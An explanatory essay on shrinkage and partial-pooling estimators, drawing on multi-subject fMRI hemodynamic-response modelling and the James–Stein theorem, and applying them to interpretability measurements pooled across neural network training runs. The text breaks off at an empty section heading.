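# Pooling interpretability findings across training runs with shrinkage models from fMRI

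## What fMRI subjects and training runs have in common

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, is a statistical method for estimating the same quantity in many related units, such as patients in different hospitals or people in a brain scanner. Each unit's estimate is a weighted average of the value from its own data and the average over all units. The fewer or noisier a unit's data, the further its estimate moves towards the overall average. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, places the technique between complete pooling, which gives every unit one shared value, and no pooling, which analyses each unit alone. Partial pooling makes estimates more stable mainly when there is little data per unit.

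In fMRI studies, every scan is noisy and no two brains respond alike. Interpretability researchers seem to face a similar problem. Two training runs of the same network from different random starting points tend to produce networks that behave almost identically but differ internally, and the methods for measuring those internals are also noisy. How far shrinkage models carry over from fMRI to training runs depends on how much the two situations share.

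### An fMRI experiment

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through its effect on blood. Active tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood than it uses, so the local concentration of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. Because deoxygenated haemoglobin weakens the magnetic signal, the signal then rises. The scanner records this signal in small boxes called voxels. *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008) gives typical figures for the time: voxels of about 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres, roughly 100,000 voxels per image, a new image every two seconds or so, and 10 to 40 people per study. Neighbouring voxels make up regions, such as the secondary somatosensory cortex, which helps process pain.

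The fMRI signal lags neural activity because blood flow responds slowly. The signal starts to rise about two seconds after a burst of activity, peaks at five to eight seconds, and then dips below its starting level for roughly ten more seconds. This time course is the hemodynamic response function (HRF). Many analyses assume one standard shape for everyone, although the timing and shape vary between brain regions and between people, partly because the layout of blood vessels varies too.

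*A Hierarchical Model for Simultaneous Detection and Estimation in Multi-subject fMRI Studies* (Degras and Lindquist, 2018) analyses an experiment that will serve as an example. While each of twenty volunteers lay in a scanner, a device heated a spot on their left forearm 48 times for ten seconds, twelve times at each of four temperatures from warm to nearly intolerable. The scanner took an image every two seconds, about 1,100 per person.

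In the standard analysis of how strongly one voxel responds to the hottest stimulus, the researcher first predicts the signal a responding voxel should produce, using the times the heat came on and the HRF. A regression then finds the amplitude at which the predicted signal best fits the recorded one. This gives one estimate per person for that voxel, with a standard error.

The twenty numbers can be compared only if the voxel lies in the same structure in all twenty brains. Registration aligns the brains by warping each one onto a standard template, but the fit is imperfect. Lindquist warns that the warping blurs the group data, and that activity in small structures can end up in the wrong place or vanish.

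A two-level model then connects the individuals to the group. In its simplest form, with one group and one number per person,

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + e_j, \qquad \theta_j = \mu + u_j.$$

Here $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimate for person $j$, $\theta_j$ is that person's true response, and $\mu$ is the population mean. The error $e_j$ comes from noisy measurement and would shrink with more scanning. The deviation $u_j$ is a real difference between the person's true response and the population mean, so more scanning won't remove it.

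Early versions of SPM, the standard fMRI analysis software, could handle only a single level of variation, according to *SPM*, a history of the package. They did not separate variation between scans of one person from variation between people. A thousand images can firmly establish that one volunteer's brain responds to heat without showing whether anyone else's does. The developers' solution was to compute one summary per subject, then run an ordinary statistical analysis on the summaries. This two-pass procedure is still the usual approach, and as *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* points out, the group results depend on how precise the subject estimates are.

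The two-pass procedure estimates the group effect without changing each person's own estimate. In a full hierarchical model, the variation between subjects also constrains the estimate for each subject, as *Electromagnetic source reconstruction for group studies* describes for electrical and magnetic recordings of the brain. The choice hardly matters for the group mean, because the two-pass procedure gives the same result in expectation as the full analysis if every subject has the same model. Partial pooling mainly changes the individual estimates. Degras and Lindquist use it to estimate the HRF, treating each person's curve as a random draw from a population of curves to "borrow strength across subjects".

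### Repeated measurements inside neural networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Interpretability research tries to explain the network's behaviour from its weights and activations. Most of the examples here come from language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one.

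A run is one complete training of a network, and a seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as its starting weights. Pythia, a family of open language models, includes nine runs of its 160-million-parameter model with different seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment in a run, such as after 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. A variant is a model that developers derive from another. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is Llama-3.2-1B after further training to follow instructions.

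In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues measured how much the seed alone can affect a network's activations. They trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy. They then showed each copy the same 1,000 pictures and calculated the distance between the activations for each pair of pictures at every layer. In the first layer, these distances were closely matched across copies. By the last layer, two copies shared on average only 44% of the variance in the distances. Mehrer and colleagues concluded that networks should be "treated similarly to experimental participants", with inferences drawn from groups of them.

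Within a run, researchers usually measure a component or a feature. One kind of component is an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads carry it mostly from the previous token. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent something, such as the text being in French. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a French sentence about cooking, the sum might include one feature for French and another for food.

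An attribution score is a number for how much a component or feature contributes to a chosen output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define it for a component $e$ as

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $x$ is a prompt (the text that goes into the model), $x_{\text{corr}}$ is a corrupted version of it, $M_e$ is the component's activation and $Y$ is some measure of the output. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites one activation with the value it would have had on the corrupted prompt, and records the change in the output.

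In one task, the model receives a year and must produce a later one. Suppose the model assigns 0.60 more probability to valid years than to invalid ones, and this margin falls to 0.45 when the researcher overwrites the activation of one head. The head's score on this prompt is −0.15. If two other prompts give scores of −0.05 and −0.25, the average over the three is also −0.15. That average is an estimate of the mean score over every prompt of this type that the researcher could have used, which is called the estimand.

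Researchers use such scores to select a circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The best-known example pairs a head that tracks the previous token with an "induction head", so that when a token recurs, the model predicts whatever followed it last time. Méloux and colleagues found that the selected circuit can change a good deal depending on which prompts are sampled. One of their suggestions for future work is to replace the plain average over prompts with a shrinkage estimator.

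### How the two line up

Interpretability researchers have already drawn on brain imaging for a warning about false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" voxels because they ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activations on 300 film reviews showed apparent traces of sentiment in an uncorrected analysis. The paper proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and recommends Bayesian models and meta-analysis for combining evidence. Pooling across training runs extends the comparison, since it needs a counterpart for each part of the fMRI design.

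| In fMRI | In interpretability | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Run | Good: similar individuals with real internal differences |
| Region | Component or feature | Weak: networks have no template brain |
| Stimulus | Prompt | Good: every run can receive the same prompts |
| HRF | A feature's curve over training | Weak: similar in form, different in kind |

The comparison is weakest in the row for regions. Anatomy gives all healthy brains roughly the same layout, and registration relies on that. But Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that heads within a layer have no natural order. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the fifth head of layer 3 to do the same job in different runs. SAE features raise the same difficulty, and separately trained SAEs can also learn different features.

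Trott's experiment shows how serious this problem is and how a researcher can sometimes get around it. Trott examined 36 training runs, nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, at 16 checkpoints each. For every head, Trott computed the average share of attention that went to the immediately preceding token, then kept the highest value in each network. These maxima rose at nearly the same time in all runs, at around 1,000 steps or two billion tokens, and curves from runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' locations were far less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run, and agreement on position was low across sizes. Taking the maximum made the runs comparable without matching heads, but only because the question was about the strongest head, regardless of its location.

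Those curves are also the best case for the last row of the table. Like HRFs, they share a general shape but differ in timing and height, and Degras and Lindquist's model is meant for such curves. But an HRF lasts about half a minute and recurs with every stimulus, whereas a run goes through training once. Researchers also usually want to know about a feature's curve itself, whereas the HRF, which reflects blood vessels as much as neurons, obscures the neural activity they want to study.

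Prompts correspond well to stimuli, but the noise has different sources. A person who feels the same heat twice gives two different recordings, whereas a network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same prompt every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. With enough computation, a researcher can also calculate a component's effect on that prompt exactly. The uncertainty about one run therefore comes from the limited number of prompts and from the fast approximations researchers use when exact calculation would take too much compute. The resulting squared standard error is the within-run variance, which corresponds to the variance of $e_j$ in the model above. The between-run variance, which corresponds to the variance of $u_j$, measures how much the true values differ from run to run.

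The table has no separate rows for checkpoints or variants. A later checkpoint is more like a second scan of the same subject than a new subject, and a variant inherits most of its properties from its parent model.

### The argument for pooling across runs

Researchers already use partial pooling to study AI behaviour. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks, and the pooling supports the estimates for combinations with few observations. In behavioural studies, shared tasks give the models something clear in common. Measurements of internals have no ready-made common scale, so the case for pooling them has to rest on explicit assumptions.

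1. Each run supplies a measurement of the same quantity. If the number from one run describes a head that tracks the previous token, the numbers from the other runs must describe that too.
2. The data allow a researcher to tell noise from real differences between runs. The weights in partial pooling depend on the sizes of the within-run and between-run variances, so the researcher needs a usable estimate of each.
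3. The runs are exchangeable, perhaps after adjustment for known differences such as model size. Exchangeability is a judgement that swapping the labels of the runs would not change what one expects of them.
4. The population of true values has roughly the shape that the model assumes, which is most often a single bell curve around one mean.

On average, partial pooling gives estimates closer to the runs' true values than analyzing each run separately or using a plain average of all the runs.

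## Partial pooling and how much to shrink

Suppose a researcher trains a network six times from different seeds, finds what looks like the same feature in every run, and measures its attribution score in each. The six scores, invented for this example, are 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.15. The fifth run has the highest score, but with a standard error this large, random variation in the prompts could account for much of its lead.

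With no pooling, the estimate for the fifth run is 0.70. With complete pooling, it is the mean of all six scores, 0.40, which would be right if the feature mattered equally in every run and the scores differed only through noise. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two, depending on how much of the spread among the scores is noise.

### The two-level normal model

The two-level model from the fMRI example carries over, with runs in place of people. Let $y_j$ be the measured score in run $j$ and $\theta_j$ the true score, and suppose that both the noise and the real differences between runs follow normal distributions (bell curves):

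$$y_j \mid \theta_j \sim N(\theta_j, s^2), \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, t^2).$$

Here $s^2$ is the within-run variance, $t^2$ is the between-run variance and $\mu$ is the population mean. Assume for now that all three are known. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $\theta_j$ given the measured score is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(y_j-\theta_j)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta_j-\mu)^2}{2t^2}\right).$$

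The first factor peaks at the run's own score and the second at the population mean. Their product is another normal curve, whose peak is the partially pooled estimate:

$$\tilde\theta_j=\frac{y_j/s^2+\mu/t^2}{1/s^2+1/t^2}=\mu+w\,(y_j-\mu), \qquad w=\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}.$$

The shrinkage weight $w$ is the share of the estimate that comes from the run's own data. If the runs do not really differ, $t^2$ is zero, $w$ is zero, and the formula reduces to complete pooling. If their differences are much larger than the noise, $w$ is close to one and there is almost no pooling.

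In practice the researcher has to estimate $\mu$ and $t^2$ from the same six scores. Their mean, 0.40, is the estimate of $\mu$. The scores vary because the runs differ and because the measurements are noisy, so their variance should be about $t^2 + s^2$. The sample variance is 0.04 and the noise accounts for $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, which leaves 0.0175 for $t^2$. The weight is then 0.0175/0.04 = 0.4375.

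With that weight, the fifth run's estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.53 and the first run's rises from 0.10 to 0.27. The runs that scored 0.30 and 0.50 move to 0.36 and 0.44, and the two at 0.40 don't change. The estimates also become more precise. If $\mu$ and $t^2$ were exactly right, the remaining uncertainty about each run would be $s\sqrt{w}$, or 0.10 instead of 0.15.

When standard errors differ, so do the weights. If the fifth run had a standard error of 0.30, perhaps because the researcher tried fewer prompts on it, and $\mu$ and $t^2$ stayed fixed, its weight would drop to 0.16 and its estimate to 0.45. That is barely above the estimate of 0.44 for the run that scored 0.50.

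Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, show how much shrinkage can change a ranking. They analysed rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its estimate to 3.5% above expectation and moved it from first place to twelfth. The second-place city was 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. Ranking training runs by a feature's raw score would have the same flaw, because noisy runs are more likely to reach the top by chance.

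Partial pooling can help even when the weight isn't exactly right. *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* compares the two methods by their squared error, averaged over all the units. Partial pooling has the smaller expected error as long as the variance of the true values in the sample is below $2t^2 + s^2$, where $t^2$ is the value used in the weight. In the six-run example the limit is 0.0575, more than three times the estimated between-run variance. Lindley and Smith also warn that the formula suits only exchangeable units. In a crop trial with control and experimental varieties, for example, they would pool each group separately.

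### The James–Stein theorem

The two-level model assumes that the true scores come from a normal population, but shrinkage can reduce the total error even without that assumption. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered several unknown numbers, each measured once with independent normal noise. The obvious estimate of each number is its own measurement. Stein proved that with three or more numbers, some other method does at least as well for all possible true values and better for some. No such method exists for one or two numbers.

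James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, supplied a simple formula in 1961. Let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be independent and normal, with unknown means $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ and the same known variance $s^2$. The James–Stein estimator is

$$\tilde\theta_j^{JS}=\left(1-\frac{(N-2)s^2}{\sum_k y_k^2}\right)y_j.$$

The theorem states that if $N \ge 3$, then

$$E\sum_j\left(\tilde\theta_j^{JS}-\theta_j\right)^2 \;<\; E\sum_j\left(y_j-\theta_j\right)^2 = N s^2$$

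for every possible set of true values. The true values here are fixed numbers rather than draws from a population, and the expectation is over the noise alone.

Stein's informal explanation is that noise makes a set of measurements too large as a group. On average, the sum of the squared measurements exceeds the sum of the squared true values by $Ns^2$. Pulling all the measurements inwards corrects for this, even though nobody can tell which ones are too high and which too low. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof, in which the total expected error of the new estimator works out to

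$$s^2\left[N-(N-2)^2 s^2\,E\!\left(\frac{1}{\sum_k y_k^2}\right)\right].$$

The subtracted term is always positive, so the total is always below $Ns^2$. The gain is greatest when all the true values are zero, where the total error is $2s^2$ however many numbers there are. The gain gets smaller as the true values move away from zero. James and Stein also state a version for noise that isn't normal, which is useful for attribution scores because they are averages over prompts and only roughly normal.

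Zero is a poor target for scores that cluster around 0.40. Efron and Morris follow a suggestion by Lindley and shrink towards the mean of the measurements instead:

$$\tilde\theta_j=\bar y+\left(1-\frac{(N-3)s^2}{S}\right)(y_j-\bar y), \qquad S=\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2.$$

The theorem still holds, but it now needs at least four units, because we also have to estimate the target from the data. For the six runs, $S$ is 0.20 and the weight is $1 - 3\times0.0225/0.20 = 0.66$. The fifth run's estimate is then 0.60.

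The gains can be large in practice. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. They included one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, to make the test harder. The James–Stein weight on each player's own record was only 0.21. After a transformation that gave all the players the same noise variance, the shrunken predictions had a total squared error of 5.01, against 17.56 for predictions that repeated the early averages. The shrunken prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

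### How well six runs determine the weight

The two methods gave weights of 0.44 and 0.66 for the same six scores because they estimate $1/(t^2+s^2)$ differently. The sample variance, $S/(N-1)$, is correct on average as an estimate of $t^2 + s^2$, but its reciprocal is too high on average by a factor of $(N-1)/(N-3)$, so using it tends to shrink the estimates too much. The James–Stein formula removes this bias. The factor is 5/3 with six runs, but with a hundred runs it would be 1.02 and the two weights would nearly agree.

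The weight $w$ is still imprecise after the bias is corrected. Under the normal model, a 95% confidence interval for $t^2 + s^2$ runs from 0.016 to 0.24. The corresponding interval for $w$ runs from 0 to 0.91, almost the whole range from complete pooling to no pooling. Even with sixty runs and the same sample variance, the interval for $w$ would run from 0.22 to 0.62.

This uncertainty removes a good part of the benefit of partial pooling. If $t^2$ is 0.0175, partial pooling reduces the expected total squared error of six runs by 47% compared with no pooling when the researcher knows $t^2$, and by 28% when the James–Stein rule estimates the weight from the six scores.

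A fully Bayesian analysis gives $t$, the between-run standard deviation, a prior distribution and averages over plausible values of $t$ instead of picking one. Each value implies a weight, and the final estimate uses the average weight. The prior matters most when there are few units, as Gelman (2006) shows in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*. One of Gelman's examples is a study of coaching for a school admissions test, with an estimated effect from each of eight schools.

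For the eight schools, a flat prior on the standard deviation worked well. An inverse-gamma prior on the variance, which was popular at the time and meant to be neutral, pushed the between-school differences towards zero. It has a sharp peak close to zero, where the likelihood is usually high enough for the peak to dominate. The six runs have the same problem, since the likelihood at $t = 0$ is still about 60% of its maximum. Gelman points out that no data set can rule out a between-group variance of zero in this model.

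With only the first three schools, the flat prior erred in the other direction, giving too little shrinkage because it left a long tail of implausibly large values for the standard deviation. Gelman instead used a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly, so large values are unlikely but still possible. The analyst sets its scale a little above the expected standard deviation. Gelman recommends starting with a flat prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. Six runs is just above that cutoff.

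Later work mostly supports this advice. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. Half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation in most simulation settings in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), though inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

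The table applies five methods to the six runs. For the two Bayesian methods, it gives the average weight.

| Method | Weight | Estimate for the fifth run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Half-Cauchy prior on $t$, scale 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Sample variance minus noise variance | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Flat prior on $t$ | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| James–Stein | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The largest weight is twice the smallest, but the estimates for the fifth run differ by only 0.10, less than that run's standard error. The choice of method therefore matters more for claims about how much the runs differ than for any one run's score.

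It matters most when the estimate of $t^2$ is zero. Suppose the six scores had been 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.35. Their mean is still 0.40, but their sample variance is 0.008, less than the noise variance of 0.0225. Subtracting the noise variance gives a negative number, so the usual estimate of $t^2$ is zero and all six scores shrink to exactly 0.40. This can easily happen by chance. Even if the true between-run variance were 0.0175, six runs would give an estimate of zero about 27% of the time.

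Gelman (2011) explains in a blog post that a zero estimate usually means that the data contain little information about the variance, not that it is close to zero. Such an estimate is therefore not good evidence that the feature works identically in every run. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, note that zero estimates are common when there are few groups. Where a variance of zero is implausible, they add a penalty that keeps the estimate positive. A full Bayesian analysis also avoids the problem. With a flat prior on $t$, the average weight for the second set of scores is about 0.25, and the run that scored 0.55 gets an estimate of 0.44.

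The James–Stein formula gives these scores a weight of −0.69, which would move the highest run from 0.55 to 0.30, below the mean. The standard fix is to replace negative weights with zero. Efron and Morris note that this always lowers the expected total error, but here it brings back complete pooling. Maruyama and Takemura (2026), in *Improving the James–Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage*, offer an alternative whose weight approaches zero smoothly and never becomes negative. They prove that it, too, has a lower total error than the original James–Stein estimator.

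Uncertainty about the weight should also widen the interval around each estimate. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a correction that grows with the distance between a unit's score and the centre, so an analysis that omits it is most overconfident about the units with the most extreme scores. With 17 other units and an estimated weight of 0.21, about the same as in the baseball data, the correction leaves the interval unchanged for a unit at the centre and makes it about 2.1 times as long for a unit three standard errors away.

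### Total error and the unusual run

The James–Stein theorem guarantees a lower expected squared error summed over all the units, but not for any single unit. The same textbook chapter shows this in a simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. The noise variance was 1, and the estimator shrank towards zero. Over a thousand repetitions, shrinkage improved the estimates of the nine smaller values and reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but it raised the average squared error for the value at 4.00 from 1.08 to 2.04.

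Much worse cases are possible. Stein worked out roughly what happens when all the true values but one are zero. At worst, the expected squared error for the exception is about $N/4$ times the noise variance. With a hundred units, the worst case is an exception ten standard errors from zero, and its expected squared error is about 25 times what it would be without shrinkage. The other 99 units have a combined expected squared error of about 25 times the noise variance instead of 99, so the total still falls by about half. Stein thought concentrating so much error in one unit might be "intolerable" for some purposes.

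Clemente is a milder case. His early average was .400, the James–Stein estimate in the textbook chapter was .294, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The formula shrank his average as if he were a typical player having a lucky month, though his record in earlier years showed that he was exceptional.

One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any estimate. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, and the method loses only about 10% of the total gain from shrinkage. In the six-run example, the weight of 0.44 moves the fifth run's estimate by 0.17, slightly more than its standard error of 0.15. With the limit, the estimate would be 0.55.

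Shrinkage is usually worth the risk to unusual runs when a researcher wants accurate scores for a whole set of runs, because total squared error is then a sensible measure. It is less suitable for finding the one run in which a feature is missing or unusually strong, because it pulls that run's score towards the rest. A single mean is also a poor target if the runs fall into two clusters.

Only the total matters in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a recent method for training language models. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The model's true average reward on the problem is a good baseline because it reduces noise in the training updates. But generating answers takes a lot of compute, so there are often only a few per problem,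 and their average is a noisy estimate of the true average.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, pull each problem's average reward towards the average for the whole batch of problems. The weight again depends on the noise and on the spread between problems. The formula for the ideal weight doesn't assume normal distributions, which suits rewards that often only mark an answer as right or wrong. They leave each answer's own reward out of its baseline to avoid biasing the updates. Each update adds up contributions from the whole batch, so a poor baseline for one unusual problem does little harm if the baselines are better overall.

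In their mathematics experiments, Zeng and colleagues used batches of 64 problems with four answers each. Shrinkage raised test accuracy by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms over a baseline that used only each problem's own answers. Across four training set-ups, it cut the variance of the updates by 11% to 67%. They also trained a smaller model with two, four or eight answers per problem, repeating each setting with five seeds. Shrinkage gave the highest average accuracy in every setting, and the weight on the batch average fell as the number of answers grew. Their method probably shrinks too little, because they measure the spread between problems from the noisy averages without subtracting the noise.

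## Pooling responses whose shape differs between subjects

The shrinkage formula needs one number per unit, such as a feature's attribution score in a run. An fMRI response is a curve, and people's curves differ in timing and width as well as height. An analyst can turn each curve into one number by assuming all the curves have the same shape. But where that assumption is wrong, the numbers are biased, and adding subjects doesn't remove the bias. Degras and Lindquist pool the whole curves instead. Differing shapes cause the same problem for any measurement that forms a curve, including a feature's strength over training.

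### Fixed and flexible curves

The standard HRF in the SPM software is a large bump minus a smaller, later one:

$$h(\tau)=A\left(\frac{\tau^{5}e^{-\tau}}{5!}-\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{\tau^{15}e^{-\tau}}{15!}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the time in seconds since the stimulus. The curve peaks at about five seconds, and the analyst estimates only its height, which is set by $A$.

Fitting the wrong shape can distort that height. As a simplified case, suppose a person's response is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds, and the analyst fits the same bell curve but places it $\Delta$ seconds too early. Least squares then returns the true height multiplied by $\exp(-\Delta^2/16)$. An error of one second lowers the estimate by 6%, two seconds by 22% and four seconds by 63%. If the fitted curve has the right timing for healthy volunteers, and patients respond just as strongly but two seconds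 later, the patients will seem to respond 22% more weakly. A larger study would make this false difference look more certain.

*Towards whole brain mapping of the hemodynamic response function* reports that the shape of the hemodynamic response differs between brain regions, between tasks and between people of similar age. Average amplitude and latency varied most, and several regions departed from the standard curve.

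Lindquist, Loh and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the hemodynamic response function in fMRI*, compared seven ways of modelling the response curve on simulated data from 15 subjects. They placed 25 small active squares in a brain slice and gave each its own response shape by combining one of five onset times, one second apart, with one of five durations, from one to nine seconds. The standard curve worked for delays and durations of up to about three seconds. Beyond that, it badly underestimated the response and often failed to detect it.

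A common way to handle differences in timing is to add the standard curve's time derivative to the regression. This works because $h(\tau+\Delta)\approx h(\tau)+\Delta\,h'(\tau)$, but the approximation is good only for shifts of less than about a second. A finite impulse response (FIR) model instead estimates a separate height for every time point after the stimulus, so it can fit any shape. But it has so many unknowns that its estimated curves are very noisy unless the data are excellent.

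Flexible curves also make it hard to compare people, because each person now has several coefficients per condition. Suppose the coefficients on the standard curve and its derivative are 3 and 4 for Anna and 5 and 0 for Ben. An analyst who keeps only the coefficient on the standard curve concludes that Ben responded more strongly. Another common choice is the square root of the summed squares, which is 5 for both of them. Noise in the derivative coefficient biases this measure upward. A third option is to rebuild each person's curve and take its peak, but noise tends to make the peak too high.

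The extra noise can cancel the benefit of a better shape. Eickenberg, Frau-Pascual and Hoyos-Idrobo (2017), in *Gaussian Processes for HRF estimation for BOLD fMRI*, fitted a smooth, flexible curve to one scan of a single volunteer and used it to predict a second scan. The fitted curve predicted better than the standard curve in only three of six brain regions. In the left auditory cortex, the correlation between predicted and recorded signals rose from 0.48 to 0.56, but in the right auditory cortex it fell from 0.51 to 0.41. Eickenberg and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise and overfitting. They had also chosen voxels that responded strongly according to the standard curve, which favored that curve.

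### A population of curves

Degras and Lindquist's model has the same two levels as before, with curves in place of numbers. For person $j$ and condition $l$ (in the pain study, one of the four temperatures), the response in a given voxel is

$$h_{jl}(\tau)=h_l(\tau)+\eta_{jl}(\tau),$$

where $h_l$ is the population's curve and $\eta_{jl}$ is the person's random deviation from it. Both are sums of B-splines, which are smooth bumps $B_k(\tau)$ that each cover a short stretch of time:

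$$h_l(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{lk}B_k(\tau),\qquad \eta_{jl}(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_{jlk}B_k(\tau).$$

Each coefficient is roughly the height of the curve near that coefficient's bump, so the coefficients are easy to interpret. A list of $K$ numbers now describes each curve.

The model then separates shape from amplitude by requiring that

$$\gamma_{lk}=\beta_l\,\gamma_k.$$

All conditions share the shape $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_K$ and differ only in the amplitude $\beta_l$. The pain study used 12 splines and four temperatures, so sharing the shape cuts the number of population coefficients from 48 to 16. It also solves the comparison problem, because each condition again has one amplitude.

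Degras and Lindquist justify the rule by arguing that the shape at a given place in the brain depends mostly on physiology and little on the stimulus. The rule would fail if very painful heat made neurons active for longer as well as more active. The response to the hottest stimulus would then be wider than the others, and the model would have to fit part of the extra width as extra amplitude.

Without further constraints, many pairs of shape and amplitude describe the same curve, because doubling $\beta_l$ and halving every $\gamma_k$ leaves the curve unchanged, as does reversing all their signs. The constraint $\sum_k\gamma_k^2=1$ fixes the scale, and requiring the $\gamma_k$ with the largest absolute value to be positive fixes the sign. A negative $\beta_l$ then always means that the signal mainly falls after the stimulus.

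### Telling personal differences from noise

Let $X_j$ be the matrix of signals that each spline would produce in person $j$'s recording, given when the stimuli occurred. Leaving out nuisance signals such as head motion, the recording varies around the population's prediction with covariance

$$V_j=X_j\,\Sigma_\xi\,X_j^{\top}+V_\varepsilon.$$

The term with $\Sigma_\xi$ comes from differences between people, and $V_\varepsilon$ comes from noise within one person's recording. We can separate them because a person's deviation recurs each time the stimulus does, while noise is unrelated to the stimulus times. If someone's signal is unusually high eight seconds after nearly every heat pulse, the excess is probably part of that person's response rather than noise.

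The estimation has five steps.

1. For each voxel, estimate a rough population curve per condition by least squares. A penalty discourages departures from plausible shapes, such as the standard HRF and its time derivative. This step ignores the shared-shape rule and the covariances.
2. Subtract the rough curves from the recordings and estimate each person's deviation by ordinary least squares. Use the remainder to estimate the size of the noise and how much it carries over from one image to the next. All voxels in an anatomical region get the same values, the medians over people and voxels.
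3. Estimate how strongly deviations at nearby times correlate. Maximum likelihood is slow here, so run it on a random sample of about 1,000 voxels and use a summary such as the median everywhere.
4. For each voxel, find the between-subject variances that bring the model's covariances closest to those of the residuals from step 1, without letting any variance go below zero.
5. Estimate the population amplitudes and shape again, this time weighting the data by the estimated covariances and imposing the shared-shape rule. The amplitudes are easy to compute for a fixed shape and the shape for fixed amplitudes, so the algorithm alternates between them until they stop changing.

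The last step can converge to a local optimum, so the method needs a good starting curve from step 1.

The model also gives an estimate of each person's deviation. If $r_j$ is the person's recording minus the population's prediction, the estimate is

$$\tilde\xi_j=\left(X_j^{\top}V_\varepsilon^{-1}X_j+\Sigma_\xi^{-1}\right)^{-1}X_j^{\top}V_\varepsilon^{-1}\,r_j.$$

This is the shrinkage formula in matrix form. With one coefficient, it multiplies the raw deviation by the shrinkage weight $w$. With several, it also uses the correlations between them. Suppose a curve has two coefficients, each with a noise variance of 1 and a between-subject variance of 1. If the two deviations are uncorrelated in the population, both get a weight of 0.5. If they have a correlation of 0.8, raw deviations of 1 and 1 shrink to 0.64 and 0.64, but raw deviations of 1 and 0 become 0.40 and 0.24. The formula shrinks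 a bump shared by two neighbouring coefficients less than an isolated spike because the shared bump is more likely to be real.

Some assumptions about $\Sigma_\xi$ are doubtful. The model gives the deviations the same variance at every point of the curve, although people who differ in the strength of their response should differ most near its peak. It also treats a person's deviations under different conditions as independent. Someone whose blood vessels respond slowly would probably have a late response at all four temperatures, and the model can't use that pattern.

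Differences in timing are also awkward to describe as deviations from a mean curve. Suppose everyone's response is the same bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds, but its timing varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The average of these curves is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, so it is 25% wider than each person's curve and its peak is 20% lower. Shrinking a late responder's curve towards this average moves it earlier but also flattens it. Curves for a feature that emerges at different training steps in different runs would be distorted in the same way unless the researcher first aligned them in time.

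*BOLD Response is more than just magnitude* (2023) describes a whole-brain analysis that penalises roughness in the population's response curve, so the data determine the curve's shape as long as it is smooth. The analysis assumes no particular response shape for individuals.

### Flexible shape or pooling?

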